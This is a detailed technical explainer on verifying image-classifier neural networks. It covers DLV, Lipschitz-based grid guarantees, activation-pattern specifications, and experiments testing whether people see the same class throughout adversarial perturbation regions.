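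For one CIFAR-10 image, they raised the limit in stages from 25 neurons to 145. The network kept the same label until the final stage, when it changed to truck. Kwiatkowska shows the same example in her slides, where the original class is ship.

The traffic-sign search used several paths. It took about 20 minutes to alter the stop sign so that the network labelled it as a speed limit of 30, with a confidence of 0.79. Altering a speed limit of 80 so that the network labelled it as 30, with a confidence of 0.99, took seconds.

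One test ran DLV on VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, using two pictures of street signs. For one picture, changing 6,346 neurons in the second layer, about 0.2% of the layer, made the network label it a birdhouse. For the other, DLV found no label change after changing 20,000 neurons, about 0.6% of the layer.

Huang and colleagues compared DLV's ability to find counterexamples with that of two existing attacks on 500 MNIST images. DLV's success rate was 52.3% with up to 75 neurons, 79% with 150 and 98% with 450, at one to two minutes per image. One of these attacks, JSMA, which chooses pixels by their calculated influence on the scores, reached 99% with smaller changes on average.

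*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, compares DLV with their newer tool, DeepGame, on the first 1,000 MNIST test images that the network classified correctly. DLV changed 13.0 pixels on average and took 181 seconds per image, while DeepGame changed 6.1 pixels and took 4 seconds.

### What a "safe" verdict covers

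A safe verdict from DLV meant that it had found no label change among the activations it tested. For the MNIST images with a limit of 40 neurons, the verdict at the first layer is narrower than general safety in several ways.

The manipulations change only the selected neurons and leave the other 21,592 values as they were for the original image. DLV selects the most extreme neurons separately for each image. The success rates above rose by 45.7 percentage points between 75 and 450 neurons, so for nearly half of the images, a search that found no counterexample with 75 neurons would have found one with 450.

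Each selected neuron takes only three values: its original value, one step above it and one step below it. The values in between are untested, and there is no argument that the steps are minimal.

DLV also leaves most combinations of these values untested. Forty neurons with three values each have about 12 billion billion combinations, but dividing them into eight features of five neurons and going through each feature once takes only about 1,944 tests. The verdict extends to the remaining combinations only if the features are independent, an assumption that DLV does not check.

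Searching deeper layers adds more tests, but the search still depends on the selection of neurons and uses the relaxed form of refinement. Because few images change only the selected neurons, even a perfect search of this region would not yield a simple statement about images, such as safety within a given distance.

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* describes a method that is guaranteed to find a misclassification if one exists for the given region and family of manipulations, provided the search is exhaustive and uses minimal steps. The experiments on images met neither condition, so their counterexamples are more informative than their "safe" verdicts. Huang and colleagues say that verification takes time exponential in the number of features and requires too much computation to be practical for larger images.

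*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey that reimplements many verifiers, calls DLV sound only when its search tree is minimal. The survey's implementation builds the tree by a rule of thumb, with two chains of steps per dimension, and the tree may not be minimal. In more than two dimensions, this also gives fewer chains than the 2^n directions needed to surround a point. Huang and colleagues reverse the terms, calling their method sound in general and complete if the manipulations are minimal. The two descriptions are compatible because Huang and colleagues judge the method as a search for counterexamples, which is complete if it misses none.

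### A finite guarantee from a Lipschitz constant

A finite search can still prove properties of the points between its steps if the scores cannot change too quickly. Huang's *Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* presents this as a condition on the step size. The 2018 survey by Huang and colleagues states that a Lipschitz constant can guarantee the minimality of manipulations, and cites the game-based paper for the proof.

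In that paper, Wu, Wicker and colleagues place a grid with spacing τ over a norm ball in the input space. Every point in the ball is within τ/2 of a grid point in L-infinity distance. If every score has the Lipschitz constant L, then by the earlier margin rule, the margin falls by at most 2L × τ/2 = Lτ from a grid point to any point within that distance. If every grid point has the same label as x and a margin of at least Lτ, no other class can overtake that label anywhere in the ball.

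For the small network at (2, 1), L is 2. With τ = 0.1, the L-infinity ball of radius 0.4 has nine grid values for each input, or 81 points. The smallest margin is in the bottom row, where x2 = 0.6 and the margin is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. This is exactly Lτ, so B cannot have the higher score anywhere in the ball. The bound alone allows a tie, but a tie would require both scores to change by the maximum at once, which, as before, is impossible in this network. The 81 tests therefore prove the whole ball safe.

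The same constant applied at the centre alone proved safety only for radii below 0.25. The grid extends the proof because each point has to cover only a small neighbourhood. The number of grid points needed rises quickly as the radius approaches the true limit of 0.5. At a radius of 0.49, the smallest margin is 0.02, so the spacing has to be 0.01 and the grid has 99 × 99 = 9,801 points.

A tighter Lipschitz constant reduces the number of tests needed. Treating the small network's margin as a single function shows that it changes by at most twice the L-infinity distance, while adding the limits for the two scores gives a bound of four times the distance. Under the tighter bound, the margin can fall by at most 0.8 within the ball of radius 0.4, so the margin of 1 at the centre proves the ball safe in one test. Wu and colleagues assume the constant is given, and note that a loose one is easy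 to compute but a tighter one improves performance.

In n dimensions, nine values per dimension give 9^n grid points, which is a 749-digit number for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Under the L2 norm, the spacing τ must also be much smaller to give the same margin, because the center of a grid cell is √n·τ/2 from the nearest grid point, or 14τ for MNIST. Wu and colleagues prove that their method's running time is polynomial in the ratio of the radius to the spacing, but exponential in the number of input dimensions.

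Their main theorem also concerns the maximum safe radius. Under the condition on the margins, the nearest counterexample on the grid is farther away than the nearest one anywhere by at most half the diagonal of a grid cell. The condition is hard to meet when the ball contains a boundary between classes. In the small network's ball of radius 0.6, the boundary is at x2 = 0.5. Whatever the spacing τ, some row of grid points is less than τ from the boundary and has a margin below 2τ. The condition requires a margin of at least Lτ = 2τ at every grid point, so no grid satisfies it. A smaller ball without a boundary can still give a proved lower limit on the safe radius, and any counterexample gives an upper limit.

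DeepGame bounds the safe radius from both sides. It treats the search as a game in which one player chooses a feature, here a group of pixels, and the other changes a value within it. Random exploration of the game finds counterexamples that lower the upper limit, while a systematic search raises the lower limit. For one MNIST image of a 4, the limits in the L2 norm were 0.012 and 2.84. Changing a single pixel by about three grey levels reaches the lower limit, and making every pixel 0.1 brighter nearly reaches the upper one. The true safe radius could be anywhere in between. One step of the systematic search could take hours once the search tree had grown.

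According to Kwiatkowska's slides, one can deduce that no counterexample exists if the random search fails to find one. This is true only if the search has covered the whole grid and the grid spacing satisfies the margin condition. Like any other failed attack, a random search that stops early does not prove that no counterexample exists.

Networks with few inputs can be verified without a Lipschitz constant. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) puts a rounding step in front of the network during both verification and use. Every input then has exactly the same scores as the grid point it rounds to, so testing the grid points covers every input. If the small network rounded its inputs to the nearest 0.1, testing the 81 points would determine whether the ball of radius 0.4 is safe. The number of tests can't exceed the number of distinct rounded inputs,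 which is manageable for a collision-avoidance network with a handful of inputs. Rounding changes the network being verified, so its accuracy needs checking again, and for images the grid is still far too large to search.

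## Regions defined by activation patterns

A norm ball is defined by a data point and a distance. A region can also be defined without a data point, by which neurons are on and which are off. In the small network, the neuron h1 is off whenever x1 + x2 is zero or less. Score A is then 0 and score B is at least 1, so the network labels every such input B, whatever the value of h2. This region is half of the plane and contains inputs as far apart as (−1, −2) and (−1000, 3).

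### Patterns that imply a label

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed using facts of this kind as specifications. Their patterns assign "on" or "off" to some of the neurons and leave the others free. For a pattern σ and a label c, the claim to prove is:

every input that follows σ has the label c.

If the claim is true, the network is safe in the general sense for the whole pattern region, and the verifier doesn't need a reference image.

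A pattern is minimal if freeing any of its neurons makes the claim false. "h1 off" is a minimal pattern for B. Freeing h1 would leave no conditions, so the region would include (2, 1), where the label is A. "h1 off and h2 on" also implies B, but it isn't minimal because h2 can be freed.

Other patterns imply no label. "Both on" contains (2, 1), labeled A, and (2, 0.4), labeled B. "h1 on and h2 off" contains (1, 2), labeled A, and (0.2, 0.3), labeled B. No pattern in this network implies A, because the boundary between the classes doesn't follow the lines where the neurons switch on or off.

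Gopinath and colleagues can still construct a region for A by adding the condition that the margin is positive. Starting from (2, 1), the region requires both neurons to be on and 2·x2 − 1 > 0, which together simplify to x1 > x2 > 0.5. Every point in this region has the label A, but only because the definition requires a positive margin.

### Convex regions and unions of them

Suppose a pattern constrains a neuron only if it also constrains every earlier neuron that feeds into it. Its region is then convex, which means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The proof works through the network layer by layer:

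1. The total entering a first-layer neuron is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Requiring the neuron to be on or off keeps the inputs on one side of a flat boundary.
2. Once the pattern fixes these states, each first-layer neuron outputs either zero or its total. Both are linear functions of the input, up to a constant.
3. The totals entering the second layer are weighted sums of these outputs, so they are linear too, and each state in that layer adds another flat boundary. The same holds for later layers.
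4. The region consists of the inputs on the required side of every boundary, and any such set is convex.

*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) also notes that the network's outputs are linear in this sense when a pattern covers all the neurons. Linear programming can then find the lowest margin in the region without splitting it into cases.

A pattern at one inner layer does not specify the states of earlier neurons. Each combination of their states gives one convex piece, and the pattern region is the union of these pieces. The union may not be convex. For example, a neuron g = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 2) added to the small network is on at (0, 3), where h1 is 3 and h2 is 0, and at (0, −3), where the two values are reversed, but it is off at the midpoint (0, 0), where both are zero. With N earlier neurons there can be up to 2^N pieces, although many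 may be empty.

A full pattern is easy to check, but Gopinath and colleagues say that its region may contain only one data point and a few close neighbours. An inner-layer pattern can group many different inputs, but the verifier has to account for every piece of the region.

### Mining and proving patterns

Gopinath and colleagues find convex regions by starting from one input and recording the state of every neuron. They then drop the recorded states one layer at a time, beginning with the last layer, and use a verifier to check each time whether the remaining states still imply the label. If the label no longer follows, they restore that layer's states and try dropping them one neuron at a time. For n layers with at most m neurons each, this takes at most n + m calls to the verifier.

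For inner layers, they learn patterns from data with a decision tree, a classifier that asks a series of yes/no questions, in this case whether particular neurons are on. Each path through the tree gives a candidate pattern. They discard any pattern with an exception in the data and rank the rest by support, the number of inputs that follow the pattern. A verifier can then check the highest-ranked patterns. If it finds a counterexample, they add to the pattern every neuron whose state is the same for all the supporting inputs. If the proof still fails, they fix all the neurons in the layer to the states that one input produces.

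For large networks, Gopinath and colleagues also accept unproved patterns that hold for a high enough share of held-out inputs, meaning inputs not used in the mining. A published "rule" of this kind may therefore be a theorem or only a statistical regularity.

Their largest proofs concern a collision-avoidance network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Of 384,221 inputs, 109,417 followed a mined pattern at layer 5 for the advice "clear of conflict". The verifier Reluplex proved a version of this pattern in under five minutes, but only after two rounds of narrowing. In one application, the narrowed pattern fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. The count of 109,417 is for the mined pattern, and fewer inputs may follow the proved one.

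The pattern also shortened proofs of rules that engineers had written. The verifier first proved that a narrowed version of the pattern implies the required advice, and then that every input covered by a rule follows that version. One proof took 7 minutes this way instead of 31. For another rule, a direct proof timed out after 12 hours. The pattern covered only part of that rule's inputs, so the researchers divided the problem into parallel jobs, the longest of which took 2 hours and 10 minutes. Like the templates in the previous sections, the pattern does not have to be meaningful to people here, because the engineers' rule is the specification.

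On a larger MNIST network, Gopinath and colleagues used patterns they had tested but not proved. If an image followed one of these patterns at an early layer, the program returned the predicted label and skipped the remaining layers. This saved 22% of the running time, but accuracy fell from 99.43% to 99.03%. Proved patterns could not have lowered accuracy, so some of these must have had exceptions.

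### Prophecy

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that automates this work. Its rules can also set thresholds on neurons' values instead of recording only whether the neurons are on. The table shows two rules for an MNIST network. Precision is the share of test images satisfying a rule that the network correctly classifies as the rule's digit. Recall is the share of all test images correctly classified as that digit that satisfy the rule.

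| Digit | Layer and conditions | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32-neuron layer, on/off | 94.66 | 18.44 | Ruled out six of nine other labels |
| 5 | 10-neuron last layer, thresholds | 100 | 78.18 | Ruled out all nine, in 15 seconds |

The rule for 5 looks much better, but it uses the last layer, which has one neuron per digit. It requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and sets upper limits on the other scores. Eight of those limits are below 2,202.6, so those eight digits cannot outscore 5. The limit for 9 is 2,664, so only 9 needs further argument. The rule therefore comes close to restating the network's output. The rule for 2 uses an earlier layer and is more informative about how the network works, but the verifier timed out on the labels 0, 1 and 3.

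These proofs also cover less than the full pattern region. Prophecy limits each pixel, and each neuron in the chosen layer, to the range found among the training images that follow the rule. If the proof fails, Prophecy sets the layer's neurons to their values for one training image. If that fails, it fixes the pixels as well. The last attempt always succeeds because the region contains a single image whose label is already known. A successful proof is therefore informative only if the reader knows which attempt succeeded.

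Gopinath and colleagues also applied the tool to CLIP, a large vision-language model, to predict when it would correctly tell cars from trucks. They didn't attempt a proof. The main rule for correct answers had no exceptions in the training data, but CLIP correctly classified only 67.0% of the held-out images that satisfied the rule. The published percentages imply that CLIP classified 100 held-out images correctly and 49 incorrectly, an overall accuracy of 67.1%, so the rule had no predictive value.

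*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) considers whether a set of extracted rules applies to a network, whether the rules contradict each other, and whether they determine the output for every input. Most versions of these problems are co-NP-complete, so, as with verification in general, no known method can check such rules quickly in every case.

### One pattern for a whole class

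Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, look for a single "neural activation pattern" that most images of a class follow. They want one mainly because norm balls around training images almost never contain new images.

For each digit, even the smallest L-infinity distance between two MNIST images is well above 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition, so a ball of that radius around one image contains no other image of the same digit. A larger radius doesn't solve the problem. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a handwritten 1 whose nearest training image is 0.53 away, but which has a counterexample only 0.2 away. Any ball around the 1 that reaches the training image therefore also contains the counterexample. In the paper's tests, balls of radius 0.2 covered none of the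 MNIST test images.

This is partly due to the L-infinity norm. Moving a pen stroke sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, which is a distance of 1. Local robustness in this norm mostly concerns small changes in brightness, while handwriting varies in other ways.

To mine a pattern for a digit, Geng and colleagues count how often each neuron is on across the training images of that digit. For a chosen threshold δ, the pattern requires a neuron to be on if it is on for at least a fraction δ of the images, and off if it is on for at most 1 − δ of them. The remaining neurons can be either on or off. Lowering δ adds neurons to the pattern, which shrinks the region.

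The threshold applies to each neuron separately. A pattern with δ = 0.99 may have hundreds of neurons, each of which can exclude up to 1% of the images, so the share of images that follow the whole pattern can be far below 99%. The table gives the results for the digit 1, which has 1,135 test images.

| δ | Images of 1 that follow the pattern | Share (%) | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
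| 1.00 | 1,124 | 99.0 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 84.5 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 40.2 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 11.1 | 0 |

The paper's headline figure, 84% of the MNIST data, comes from the second row. It applies only to the digit 1, which has the highest share, while the digit 8 has the lowest, at 71.5%. At the same threshold, 7,815 of the 10,000 test images, or 78%, follow the pattern for their own digit.

The verifier Marabou proved that the network labels every input in the input space that follows the pattern with δ = 0.99 as 1. Geng and colleagues call this a "candidate machine-checkable definition of digit 1". They also proved that no input can follow the patterns of two digits at this threshold. At δ = 1, however, they could construct an input that followed both patterns for any pair of digits.

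The proof for the digit 1 doesn't extend to all ten digits. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues took seven images that were known not to be locally robust. Around each image, they checked only the part of the L-infinity ball of radius 0.3 that followed the mined pattern for the image's label. Marabou proved a constant label for six of them. For the seventh, which the network labels 9, it found an input that follows the pattern for 9 but gets the label 4, so the mined pattern for 9 is not a valid specification on that network.

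In the six successful cases, the network still mislabels the original counterexamples. The proofs succeed because those inputs don't follow the pattern and so fall outside the region.

The evidence for photographs is weaker. Geng and colleagues tested seven CIFAR-10 images, checking one rival label for each. With δ lowered to 0.9, the verifier ruled out the rival label for three of the seven images at a radius of 0.12.

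### Making the patterns smaller

The patterns in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* include every neuron that passes the threshold, whether or not the proof needs it. The 2024 paper removes the unnecessary ones. Its basic method, Coarsen, starts from a proved pattern, removes one neuron from it and runs the verifier again. It puts the neuron back if the proof no longer succeeds.

One pass through the neurons is enough, because freeing a neuron can only enlarge the region. If freeing a neuron lets in a counterexample, freeing more neurons later can't remove it, so a neuron that was put back in the pattern never needs a second check. This assumes the verifier always reaches an answer. In the experiments, a neuron also stayed in the pattern if the verifier took more than five minutes, so some of the remaining neurons may be unnecessary.

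"Minimal" means that no single neuron can be freed. A different order of checks could lead to a smaller pattern. The table shows results for an MNIST network with 1,024 hidden neurons. Coverage is the share of test images of the digit that follow the pattern.

| Digit | Neurons before | Neurons after | Coverage before (%) | Coverage after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 | 480 | 71.51 | 98.78 |
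| 1 | 745 | 491 | 70.11 | 98.59 |
| 4 | 712 | 506 | 75.24 | 97.45 |

Coarsen needed one call for each neuron in the original pattern. With a limit of five minutes per call, digit 0 could have taken up to 63 hours. A faster version, which frees random groups of neurons together, needed 25 to 33 calls. It left 532 to 562 neurons in the patterns, with coverage of about 93% to 94%.

A third method uses adversarial examples to guess which neurons matter. A valid pattern must exclude any adversarial example with the wrong label, so at least one neuron in the pattern must have a different state from the one the example produces. The method collects all the neurons that differ across many adversarial examples and uses the verifier only to check the result. It needed 15 to 21 verifier calls, but its patterns were larger, with 618 to 699 neurons and coverage of 81% to 86%.

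The reductions were greater for a network with 128 hidden neurons that classifies breast tumours from measurements. Coarsen cut the patterns for its two classes from 102 and 93 neurons to 31 and 32, and coverage of the test data rose from about 81% to about 95%.

Geng and colleagues also estimate that the region for the digit 0 became about 100 million times larger in volume. Because an MNIST image has 784 dimensions, making every side of a box just 2.4% longer increases its volume by the same factor. The increase in coverage is better evidence that the larger region is useful.

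Some of the reported figures need checking. The initial coverage for the digit 1 is 70%, but the 2022 paper gives 84% at the same threshold, so they can't describe the same pattern on the same network. The 2024 paper's appendix also lists identical Coarsen results for the digits 0, 2 and 7, and repeats the results for 1 and 4 under other digits. This looks like a copying error, so the three digits in the main table are safer evidence.

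For VGG-19, a large network for classifying photographs, the researchers couldn't prove any patterns, so they estimated them from 8,192 neurons in the later layers. None of the adversarial examples they tested followed the pattern of its original class. This suggests that a program could use the patterns to flag suspicious inputs while the network is running. However, standard attacks like the ones they used try only to change the label. A harder test would use an attacker who knew the pattern and also tried to stay within it.

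An activation pattern is also specific to one set of weights, so further training can make an old pattern useless. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) describes a network with 16 hidden neurons that learned a two-class version of MNIST. Individual images kept switching between activation patterns even late in training.

### The circularity objection

All these patterns come from the network being verified, so a specification derived from them may show only that the network is consistent with its own behavior. For example, in their 2019 paper, Gopinath and colleagues took a handwritten 1 that their MNIST network had misclassified as a 2, extracted its activation pattern, and found a box of images in the pattern region that the network always labels 2. The pattern is useful for finding the cause of the mistake, but using it as a specification would require the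 network to make that mistake.

An extreme case is a network that labels every input "car". The pattern with no conditions then implies "car", is minimal, and covers every photograph of a car in any test set.

One reply is to test the pattern on held-out images that people have labelled. The "car" network fails this test because its pattern also covers all the photographs of birds. The MNIST patterns do much better. At δ = 0.99, 7,839 test images follow one of the ten patterns, and only 24 of them (0.3%) show a different digit from the one assigned to the pattern. The human labels didn't come from the network, so this is independent evidence that the patterns correspond to digits.

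The reply is sound, but it gives no more assurance about the label than an accuracy test does. If a pattern provably implies the label 1, the network correctly labels every image of a 1 that follows the pattern. The share of test images of 1 that follow it therefore can't exceed the network's accuracy on those images. Enlarging the region can bring that share closer to the accuracy, and the largest possible region is the set of all inputs that the network labels 1. The network mislabels any image of a 7 that follows the pattern, and an accuracy test would also count that mistake.

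Like accuracy, coverage is an average over images similar to those in the test set. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* says that most attempts to specify correctness rely on the distribution of inputs that the network will encounter. Held-out images are a sample from that distribution, but a pattern region can extend far beyond it. The proof guarantees the label 1 for every input in the region, including any that people would read as another digit or as no digit.

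It is also unclear how much we learn from the proof about a new image. Checking whether an image follows the pattern requires running at least part of the network, and running the rest reveals the label anyway. The proof doesn't establish local robustness at that image either, because the image may lie close to the edge of the region. In the small network, the input (2, 0.51) belongs to the region x1 > x2 > 0.5, where the label is always A. Lowering x2 by 0.02 takes the input out of the region and changes the label to B. Geng and colleagues' claim that their patterns verify unseen test images is therefore weaker than it would be for norm balls around those images.

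Geng and colleagues show a test image labelled 7 that follows a verified pattern for 1, although their own count for δ = 0.99 lists no such image. They argue that some images whose labels conflict with a pattern also look ambiguous to people, and that the labels may be wrong. This is plausible, since MNIST contains badly written digits. But if researchers can dismiss every exception as a labelling error, the held-out data no longer test the pattern. A fair check would be to have people relabel the disputed images without telling them what the network or the pattern predicts.

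The objection has a better answer when experts can read the specification. For the collision-avoidance network, Gopinath and colleagues translated patterns into statements about distances, angles and speeds. One statement was that when the other aircraft is 48,608 feet away at particular angles, the advice is "clear of conflict" whatever the two aircraft's speeds. Experts on the system confirmed that this property, which they had not known about, was valid. Their judgement didn't depend on the network, so they could have found the statement to be wrong.

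People can't summarise a pattern region for images in a sentence like this, but they can look at samples from it. Gopinath and colleagues drew images from boxes inside several MNIST pattern regions. Images from the full patterns looked much alike, while the inner-layer patterns grouped images of the same digit in different handwriting. Gopinath and colleagues illustrated this with eight training images and the boxes around them, far too few to establish what people would see across a 784-dimensional region.

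## Do people see one class throughout the region?

Assumption 1 is that people would give every image in the region the same class as x. Huang and colleagues report no experiment testing this. They say that their altered photographs of cars "should arguably be classified as automobiles" because they look like cars to a human eye, and they suggest showing counterexamples to human testers. Other researchers have since shown people altered images, and whether the assumption holds depends heavily on the region's radius.

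### Looking the same and having the same class

In the conference version of their paper, Huang and colleagues assume a region of images that are "indistinguishable by a human, and therefore have the same true class". This makes two claims about an image y in the region:

- People can't tell y from x.
- People give y the same class as x.

The safety argument depends only on the second claim, which can be true even when the first is false. For example, the CIFAR-10 photographs that Huang and colleagues altered by manipulating up to 500 hidden neurons had "human-recognisable modifications", but people may still have given them the original class.

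Keeping the changes small doesn't by itself guarantee the first claim. The 2017 method describes the region by a diameter in a norm that the user chooses, and nothing connects that diameter to what people can distinguish by eye.

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, measured how often people notice adversarial changes of different sizes. They recruited 330 people online and showed each person 50 images, made up of ten bird photographs and four altered copies of each, with L-infinity radii of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants said whether they thought each image had been altered.

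Participants almost always missed the smallest changes, but they detected a majority of the changes at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. The high rate at 8/255 reflects something they could see. Four fifths of the images were altered, so someone who answered "altered" every time would have done well overall, but would also have caught the smallest changes.

The survey doesn't give an exact threshold. The participants had seen examples of altered images and were looking for alterations, which made the changes easier to detect than in everyday life. But they judged one image at a time, and they might have noticed smaller changes if they had compared each image with the original.

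At a radius of 8/255, which is common for colour images, people can usually see the change in photographs like these. The survey doesn't show whether they still see the same class, because nobody asked the participants what kind of bird they saw. Someone can notice a strange grain across a picture of a hummingbird and still call it a hummingbird.

### A chain of unnoticeable steps

If a person can't tell y from x under any conditions, and x is a clear example of its class, they have no reason to give y a different class. The "therefore" in the 2017 paper is reasonable for this direct comparison, but it fails when a series of small steps leads from x to y.

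Suppose nobody can notice a change of one grey level per pixel, which is close to what the survey found for birds. Any image of a 3 can then turn into any image of a 5 in at most 255 unnoticeable steps. If images that look the same always had the same class, the following argument would be valid:

1. The first image is a 3.
2. Each later image looks the same as the one before it, so it has the same class.
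3. The last image is therefore a 3.

But people read the last image as a 5. Somewhere along the chain, two images that nobody can tell apart must have different classes.

In practice, the change from one digit to the other is probably gradual. The share of people who answer "5" rises from almost none to almost all over 255 steps, an average of 0.4 percentage points per step. An experiment that compared only neighbouring images would need tens of thousands of answers to detect this difference, even though the two ends of the chain are plainly different digits. The human oracle gives each image exactly one class, so it cannot represent this gradual change.

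Establishing Assumption 1 requires comparing every image with x itself, because looking the same does not carry over from step to step the way having the same class does. In methods such as the ladders of DLV, which build large changes out of small manipulations, the final image can look quite different from x even if no single manipulation is noticeable.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a similar mistake in a program that attacked a defence Fort had helped design. Each round of the attack correctly limited its own change to 8/255, but started from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the changes added up. The total reached 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, and could reach 160/255 after 20. A change of 83/255 was obvious to anyone who looked. The attack's developers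 acknowledged the error.

### Digits that change class within the ball

Some changed images stay close to x but belong to a different class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied what networks do with them. Their human oracle can also answer that an image belongs to no class, for example because it is an unreadable scribble. Starting from an image x that the network labels correctly, they call a changed image an invariance-based adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

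1. The network gives it the same label as x.
2. People give it a different class, and not "no class".
3. It lies within a stated distance of x.

This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, because people change their answer but the network's classification stays the same. Without the limit on distance, the definition would be trivial, because any ordinary 3 that the network misclassifies as an 8 would count as an invariance-based example for every correctly labelled 8.

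A norm ball around an image of one digit can contain an image of another. With an L-infinity radius of 0.4, a black pixel can rise to 0.4 and a white pixel can fall to 0.6, so a perturbation can draw new strokes in mid-grey and fade the old ones until both are nearly equally bright.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same five researchers, describes a classifier that can't detect such drawings. The classifier first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black, and a network then classifies the result. If the original image is purely black and white, a change of less than 0.5 never moves a pixel across the threshold, so the classifier is provably safe at that image for every L-infinity radius below 0.5. But a 1 and a 4 that look completely different to a person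 can become identical after the first step, and the classifier must then give them the same label.

Tramèr and colleagues produced images of this kind from 100 random MNIST test images. For each test image x, their program applied small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size to training images of other digits, and searched the results for one close to x. It then moved every pixel of x towards that image, by at most the radius. The program didn't use any network, so the same images could test all of them. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test images by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

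Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An attempt counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a digit other than the original. The table gives the success rates.

| L-infinity radius | Automated (%) | By hand (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21 | 26 |
| 0.4 | 37 | 88 |

Careless reading doesn't explain these results. Everyone agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% of people agreed on each of the other two.

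Assumption 1 is false for a ball if people give even one image in it a different class, so every success refutes the assumption for the ball around that test image. The percentages are minimums because a failed attempt shows only that one altered image didn't change people's answers, and the images made by hand at radius 0.4 prove that the program had missed many possibilities. An image also counted as a failure if people were divided, say 60 to 40, although the assumption is doubtful there too.

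The samples are small, so the 26%, measured on 50 images, could plausibly reflect a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 40%. The 88% is less uncertain, since even a pessimistic estimate of the true rate is above 75%.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested regions defined by the L0 norm, which limit how many pixels can change. Their program succeeded for 55 of 100 images, and the successful changes affected 26 pixels on average, or about 3% of the image. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

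### A proof that guarantees mistakes

One of the networks that Tramèr and colleagues tested came with a proof of robustness. Zhang, Chen and others, who designed it, showed in 2019 that its certified accuracy on MNIST was at least 87% for an L-infinity radius of 0.4.

On the 100 automated images at that radius, the network gave the original digit 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63% (60% according to the paper's introduction). On the images made by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. One would expect these results from a network that hardly ever changes its label, since people changed their answer on 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones.

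The proof is correct, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, but it guarantees a mistake wherever people see another digit in the ball.

As a rough estimate from the published figures, the network agrees with people throughout the ball for at most about 25% of the test images, if the 50 images made by hand are typical. If a ball contains a second digit, the network must change its label within the ball to be right everywhere. The proof rules out such a change for 87% of the test images, which leaves at most 13%. The estimate adds to this the 12% of balls in which no one had found a second digit.

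Training for robustness seems to make this kind of error more common. A network with ordinary training agreed with people on seven (33%) of the 21 successful automated images at radius 0.3. A network trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 agreed with them on none. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks with different radii and found that agreement with people fell as the training radius rose. Even networks trained for radii below 0.1 agreed with people less often than one without such training.

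Twenty-one images is a small sample, but the direction of the result is easy to explain. Training for robustness penalises every change of label within the ball, including changes that people would make. The networks in the series were also tested on images well outside the balls they had trained on, so they evidently keep the old label further out than the training required.

A test of ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white, so the test set contains nothing like the grey drawings in this experiment. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the point with an artificial dataset, which in simplified form has two numbers per input:

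- The first is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true class.
- The second is 1 or −1, and in the collected data it nearly always has the same sign as the first.

A classifier that uses only the second number is nearly always right on this data, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its label. But changing the first number by slightly more than 0.5 alters the true class, and the classifier doesn't change its label. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be a similar feature to the second number. It has little to do with what makes a digit an 8, but in this dataset it predicts 8s fairly well, and it still does so after L-infinity changes of 0.4.

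One remedy is to vary the training images in ways that shouldn't matter, so that the network can't rely on such accidents. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to the training images, the robust networks agreed with people more often, but those trained for large radii still did worse than a network with ordinary training.

### The distance to the nearest other class

For an image x, Tramèr and colleagues define the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation as

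ε\*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : people give x + Δ a class other than that of x }.

The answer "no class" doesn't count as a different class. If the radius is smaller than ε\*(x), no image in the ball belongs to a different class. If the radius is ε\*(x) or more, at least one image in the ball does, and a network that is safe for the ball mislabels it.

A radius below ε\*(x) does not quite guarantee Assumption 1. The ball could still contain an image that people can't read as any digit, whereas Assumption 1 requires them to give it the class of x.

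A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows ε\*(x). Each successful image in the experiment gives an upper limit, such as 0.3 for at least a fifth of the MNIST images that the program tried. A lower limit would require people's answers for every image in a ball. A verifier can prove such a limit for a network because it has the formula for every neuron, but nobody has such formulas for a person. Experiments can refute Assumption 1 for a particular ball or make it more or less plausible, but they can't prove it.

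Choosing a radius below ε\*(x) also excludes many images that people put in the same class as x. Tramèr and colleagues show an example in which a pineapple replaces the goldfinch in a photograph, a change with an L2 distance of 19. Random noise with the same L2 distance is barely visible. A ball of radius 19 or more around the original photograph contains the pineapple image, so a network that is safe for that ball must classify the pineapple as a goldfinch. A smaller ball excludes the noisy goldfinch, so a network that is safe for it may still misclassify the noisy image.

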